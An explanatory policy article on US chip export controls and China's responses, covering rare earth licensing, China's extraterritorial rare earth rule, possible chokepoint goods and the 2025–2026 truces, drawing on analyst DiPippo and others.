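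Allen also objects that China advanced most in the parts of the chip industry that faced no export controls, drawing on a September 2024 review of China's self-sufficiency by the research firm Bernstein. If being cut off were the main spur to progress, one would expect the controlled parts to have advanced most.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since Washington chose to restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, and China would probably have moved more slowly in those even without controls. But it is still evidence against the idea that Chinese industrial policy succeeds because of controls, since China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without a comparable American ban.

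### What the spending has achieved

DiPippo gave no figures on the podcast for China's output of AI chips or for the share of Chinese-made machines in its factories. The evidence on results is less favourable to China than the evidence on spending.

Investment seems to be going to the parts of the chip industry that the controls hurt. The Cipher Brief reports that total investment in Chinese chips fell slightly in early 2025, while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent. Kyle Chan, lead author of a RAND paper DiPippo co-wrote, told a House committee that China is trying to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain (Chan's written testimony).

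China nevertheless remained the world's largest chip importer in September 2025, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. Import figures somewhat overstate China's dependence on foreign chips, because Chinese factories put many of them into phones and computers for export. But China would hardly need to import so many if it were close to meeting the 70 percent target.

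The gap is widest in the most advanced chips. In his December 2025 Senate testimony, published by CSIS as *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen said that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. He thinks Chinese chipmakers might now be level with the world's leaders, or close to it, if the first Trump administration had not kept extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from them. Nobody can test that directly. As more easily checked evidence that the shortage matters, he quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

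Liang has an interest in explaining his company's difficulties this way, but his complaint concerns the central point of DiPippo's argument. Industrial policy supplies money. If a company isn't short of money, more of it will help only slowly, through domestic chips that may take years to become good enough.

Memory is a second bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, so making more processors doesn't automatically produce more usable AI chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* notes that CXMT, China's leading memory company, can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines either, though it has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC. The same article says China has advanced quickly in older types of chip, for which it could still buy the machines.

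Chinese AI companies have less computing power partly because of the controls, but Chan's testimony also mentions that Chinese chips perform worse and are in limited supply, and that Chinese start-ups can raise much less capital. The problems with Chinese chips are partly a result of the equipment controls. The lack of capital has more to do with investors, and it would remain even if Washington lifted every restriction.

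DiPippo co-wrote a RAND paper on China's industrial policy for AI, *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), that gives much the same assessment. It found that state support was making Chinese AI companies more competitive, mainly by adding talent, capital and subsidised computing power to a strong private sector. But it listed the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment among the obstacles that are hard to overcome "even with massive state support". It also criticised China's distribution of its scarce AI chips among companies as inefficient. DiPippo and his co-authors expected China to stay at least a close second to the United States.

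That paper appeared 14 months before the podcast, and the two are compatible, because the controls can push China to spend more while reducing what it gets for the money. Chan and colleagues say this leaves Chinese companies to choose between putting their limited computing power and funds into better models now and putting them into a supply chain that future sanctions can't reach. An engineer who spends a year adapting software to a Chinese chip can't spend it improving a model. The work is worthwhile only if the Chinese chips eventually become competitive. If they do, the benefit will last, because the US government will have lost its leverage over that customer.

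By 2026 that point had not arrived for the best chips. DiPippo and colleagues write that replacing foreign products with Chinese ones still means worse performance and higher costs in advanced semiconductors, unlike in industries where China already leads. They also see a risk that companies will increasingly buy domestic products to satisfy officials, which would weaken the competition that made Chinese manufacturers strong. Beijing also appears to consider the problem unsolved. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies and lists chips first.

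## Chinese retaliation and DiPippo's 2026 view of further controls

Besides funding its own chip industry, China has answered American controls with export controls of its own. It began in 2023 with gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In April 2025 it added certain rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. DiPippo thinks an exchange in the autumn of 2025 changed what Washington believes it can do to China without provoking retaliation.

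### From the 50 percent rule to the Busan truce

The exchange began with the 50 percent rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *BIS to suspend 50 percent ownership rule* (2025). Before then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to such subsidiaries. BIS modelled it on a US Treasury rule that adds up the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a factory and another owns 20 percent, the factory faces the same restrictions as its owners.

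Ten days later, on 9 October, China greatly widened its controls on rare earths and announced controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. DiPippo said on Trivium China's podcast that Washington had misread Beijing and not expected such a forceful response to the 50 percent rule. The rare earth notice contains product lists, chip thresholds and a template for declarations, so Chinese officials had probably drafted much of it before the American rule appeared. The 50 percent rule may have determined when they issued it.

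Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China would suspend its 9 October controls, and the United States would suspend the 50 percent rule for a year from 10 November, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, the law firm Wiley describes the two suspensions as a direct exchange.

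In *Tech War 2.0*, a paper for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, Teer (2025) reads the truce much as DiPippo does. He argues that China's mineral restrictions forced Washington to bargain over national security controls it had called non-negotiable. But the American concessions in the White House's account cover tariffs, port measures and the 50 percent rule, not the October 2022 controls. Busan is therefore good evidence that China can stop a new control, but much weaker evidence that it can make Washington give up an existing one.

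### How Chinese licensing works

DiPippo gave several reasons why China prefers licensing rare earth exports to banning them. Foreign companies have to explain what they need when they apply for a licence, so Beijing learns something about the supply chain from each application. With enough applications, officials can estimate total demand and notice when a company or country orders more than it seems to use. The excess may be going into a stockpile or to a buyer China wants to cut off.

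Preventing foreign companies from stockpiling makes China's later threats more effective. Suppose a motor maker uses ten tonnes of magnets a month. With 120 tonnes in a warehouse, it can ignore a Chinese export ban for a year. If China licenses only what the company needs each month, a ban endangers production within weeks. Beijing can then raise the pressure quickly, and ease it just as quickly once it gets what it wants.

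ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* also describes the restrictions as a way to gather information about importers. EUISS (2026) reports that Beijing let exports of most controlled materials rise again in the second half of 2025, but only to lower, strictly controlled levels. A complete cut-off would have given other countries a much stronger reason to build their own supply.

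Cory Combs, who researches supply chains at Trivium and appeared on the podcast with DiPippo, doubts that China will ever drop a licensing requirement. He expects Beijing to vary how strictly it applies the requirement instead. The Busan truce fits that pattern, since it paused the October measures while companies kept applying for licences under earlier ones. The White House overstated the truce's effect when it claimed that the deal effectively removed all Chinese mineral controls imposed since 2023.

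However, licensing aimed at one country can also hurt others that China has no quarrel with, and give them a reason to look for new suppliers. Combs said Beijing treats its cut-off of critical minerals to Japan as a matter between the two countries, but Japanese companies process those minerals into products that the rest of the world needs.

### China's version of the foreign direct product rule

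The part of the October package that most alarmed Western governments applied to goods made outside China. DiPippo called it the Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule. The law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes it as China's first use of such a rule for rare earths.

The Chinese text, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), compares with the American rule for advanced chips as follows:

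| | US rule of October 2022 | Chinese rule of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the home country | American technology or software used in production | Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of the item, or Chinese rare earth technology used in production |
| Goods | Chips above two performance thresholds | Listed magnets and sputtering targets, and parts that contain the magnets |
| Destination | China | Any country outside China |
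| Licences | Presumption of denial in most cases | Denial in principle for military and blacklisted users, case-by-case review for advanced chips |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with later changes | Suspended |

Sputtering targets are pieces of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films. The notice singles out exports used for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, the same threshold BIS set in 2022, and for memory chips with at least 256 layers. As written, China's case-by-case review is milder than the American presumption of denial.

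The 0.1 percent threshold is so low that a $1,000 electric motor would reach it with one dollar's worth of the listed rare earths. The United States also has a rule based on the value of controlled content in foreign goods, but its usual threshold for exports to China is 25 percent. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that the Chinese controls use terms similar to the American ones but cover a wide range of commercial goods regardless of military use.

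DiPippo said that, read literally, the rule seemed to cover anything with more than a negligible amount of Chinese rare earths. His example was a Chinese battery in a car built in Poland and sold in France. The rule is narrower than that, because it covers seven metals used in particular magnets and targets. The car's motor would be a better example than its battery. But the rule also requires sellers to pass a declaration down the supply chain. Under the declaration, a finished product that can be used on its own needs a Chinese licence for export if the listed rare earths exceed 0.1 percent of its value. So his description of the rule's reach is closer to the text than his example suggests.

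Nobody knows how well China could enforce its provisions on foreign-made goods, because the truce stopped them before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. The American rule works because advanced chip factories need American equipment, but China would have to find tiny quantities of metal in goods that pass between foreign companies. DiPippo thinks information from licence applications could make that easier in future, and he doesn't expect Beijing to abandon its rule.

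### Chokepoints beyond rare earths

Rare earths give China this power only until other countries can process enough of their own, which DiPippo thinks will take at least five years. In a Eurasia Group paper, *China's Chokepoint Leverage Goes Beyond Critical Minerals*, he and Amanda Hsiao looked for other goods China could use in their place.

They used the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System, the international customs classification of traded goods, to count the intermediate goods in which China has at least half of the world market by both value and volume. Requiring both excludes goods in which China sells most of the tonnage but other countries sell the expensive versions. About 300 categories qualified. DiPippo said the number had risen almost in a straight line since 2022 and was on course to reach 400 by the end of the decade.

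Going from 300 to 400 categories in about four years means adding 25 a year, and the projection assumes that the trend continues. The count is also a rough guide to chokepoints, because one six-digit category can combine a simple chemical that many countries make with a purer grade that only China sells. DiPippo acknowledged that a company studying its own risks would need much finer data, but countries define their longer codes differently. Trade data also leave out goods that countries make and use at home, so China's share of exports can exceed its share of production. A seller with half the market has little power if others could start making the product within months.

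That is why DiPippo also proposed five tests of whether a good would make an effective weapon for Beijing:

1. Would losing it hurt the target's economy?
2. How hard is it to replace?
3. How much would Chinese companies lose?
4. Can China enforce the restriction?
5. How much would it damage China's reputation?

He discussed rare earths and batteries but did not score them on each test. His remarks and two figures from Combs suggest the comparison below. The last two entries for batteries are inferences.

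| Test | Rare earths | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the target | High, across many industries | High in Europe and poorer countries, lower in the United States |
| Difficulty of replacement | High, because China controls processing | High while China keeps its technical lead |
| Cost to China | Low: the whole industry is worth $1–2 billion | High: exports exceed $60 billion a year |
| Enforcement | Easier: two state firms and licensing data | Harder: large private firms and less data |
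| Damage to reputation | Limited, because many uses are military | Greater, because most uses are civilian |

The third test makes the biggest difference. If China stopped a tenth of its battery exports, its companies would lose more than $6 billion in sales, at least three times the value of the entire rare earth industry. They would also lose money they now spend on developing better batteries.

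DiPippo said that during the 2025 trade war, Chinese contacts hinted privately that Beijing might restrict the supply of pharmaceutical ingredients. He doubts that it would, because other countries could accuse it of killing patients. He thinks Beijing is more likely to restrict industrial chemicals and certain other materials. These are used early in production, few voters would notice their absence, and China would lose little revenue.

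Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* also finds that China dominates goods further down the supply chain, such as silicon wafers and rare earth magnets. But DiPippo doesn't expect any other group of goods to give Beijing as much leverage at as low a cost as critical minerals do. He expects Beijing to combine several weaker restrictions and vary them by country. If Western countries solved their rare earth problem, China would still have leverage, but using it would probably cost China more.

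The second test depends partly on how early other countries act. DiPippo evidently said on the podcast that the West had known about its dependence on Chinese rare earth processing for 15 or 16 years, but had begun a concerted effort to reduce it only about a year earlier. The transcript attributes this answer to Combs, but it replies to a question from Combs.

### What DiPippo expects of future controls

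DiPippo thinks China now retaliates over much smaller matters than it used to. Ten years ago it retaliated only in certain cases, mostly by blocking imports. It now has export control laws that resemble the American ones, and it answers almost every Western measure with a similar one. He thinks many of these responses are meant as signals and do little damage.

Two cases from the summer of 2026 fit this description. In June, after the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Both are part of the American effort to replace Chinese rare earths. On 5 August, China responded to US restrictions on goods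 ranging from cotton to drones and robots. It tightened controls on drone parts and opened a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, the newspaper reported in *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

DiPippo concludes that China is trying to teach Western governments that they can't restrict its companies without consequences. To the extent that they accept this, they will have to be more careful, and will probably have to rely less on export controls and perhaps tariffs. He thinks President Trump has already accepted it to some degree. For example, he said the White House hesitated to ban Chinese AI models because it expected China to restrict rare earths again, after which the United States would probably have to back down.

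DiPippo was forecasting what governments will feel able to do, and he didn't call for the repeal of the October 2022 controls. He even saw a possible benefit in the United States and China each being able to do the other serious damage, since they may then leave each other alone, although either could still misjudge the other, as Washington did in 2025.

His forecast had mixed results in November 2026. On 9 November both governments extended the truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the 50 percent rule on hold until 10 January 2027, and China suspended its October 2025 controls until the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). To that point, Washington had acted as DiPippo would expect.

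A week later, just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Rhodium Group considers it the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. Fear of retaliation had not stopped BIS from issuing it. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit on 19 November left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

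Yet on 24 November China extended another concession, keeping its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on dual-use exports to the American military stayed in force.

China may have decided that the new rule wasn't worth a crisis, or it may be waiting to retaliate. The first suspensions ran for a year, but the extensions last only two months, so China can retaliate in January by letting them expire.

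### The case for keeping chip controls tight

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States has the advantage in escalation, so he disputes DiPippo's premise that Washington would probably have to back down after another round of rare earth restrictions.

The disagreement is about what happens after China retaliates. The United States could respond by withholding more of the parts, software and repair services that Chinese chip factories depend on. China could then restrict more minerals or start on chemicals. The advantage lies with the side that can keep adding pressure while accepting the harm to itself. Busan supports DiPippo's view, because Washington gave way on the 50 percent rule. But that was one administration's choice in one dispute, and a government may settle early even though it has stronger measures left.

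American leverage also depends on enforcement, because a threat to cut off chips is weaker against a buyer who can smuggle them or rent them abroad. McGuire discussed the loopholes in the chip controls in November 2026 on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*.

David Feith, a former US national security official, and Sam Bresnick, a researcher on Chinese technology, defend tight chip controls. They can accept that China is able to retaliate, but they must argue that limiting China's computing power is worth the retaliation, which therefore doesn't justify fewer controls. DiPippo's conclusion is compatible with this position, since it applies only to the extent that Western governments let Chinese threats restrain them.

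The value of tight controls depends partly on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies. In the first, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips from big American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
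|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But DiPippo argues that the controls stimulate Chinese industry. In an extreme case, production would grow slowly without strict enforcement and quickly with it, purely because of the controls. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have risked retaliation for no lasting gain.

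The United States would still have had the larger lead in 2027. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many other supporters of tight controls think the country has only a limited time to use its advantage, because AI may soon be able to build its own successors. If they are right, having a twelvefold lead in 2027 instead of a sevenfold one could matter more than anything that happens by 2030.
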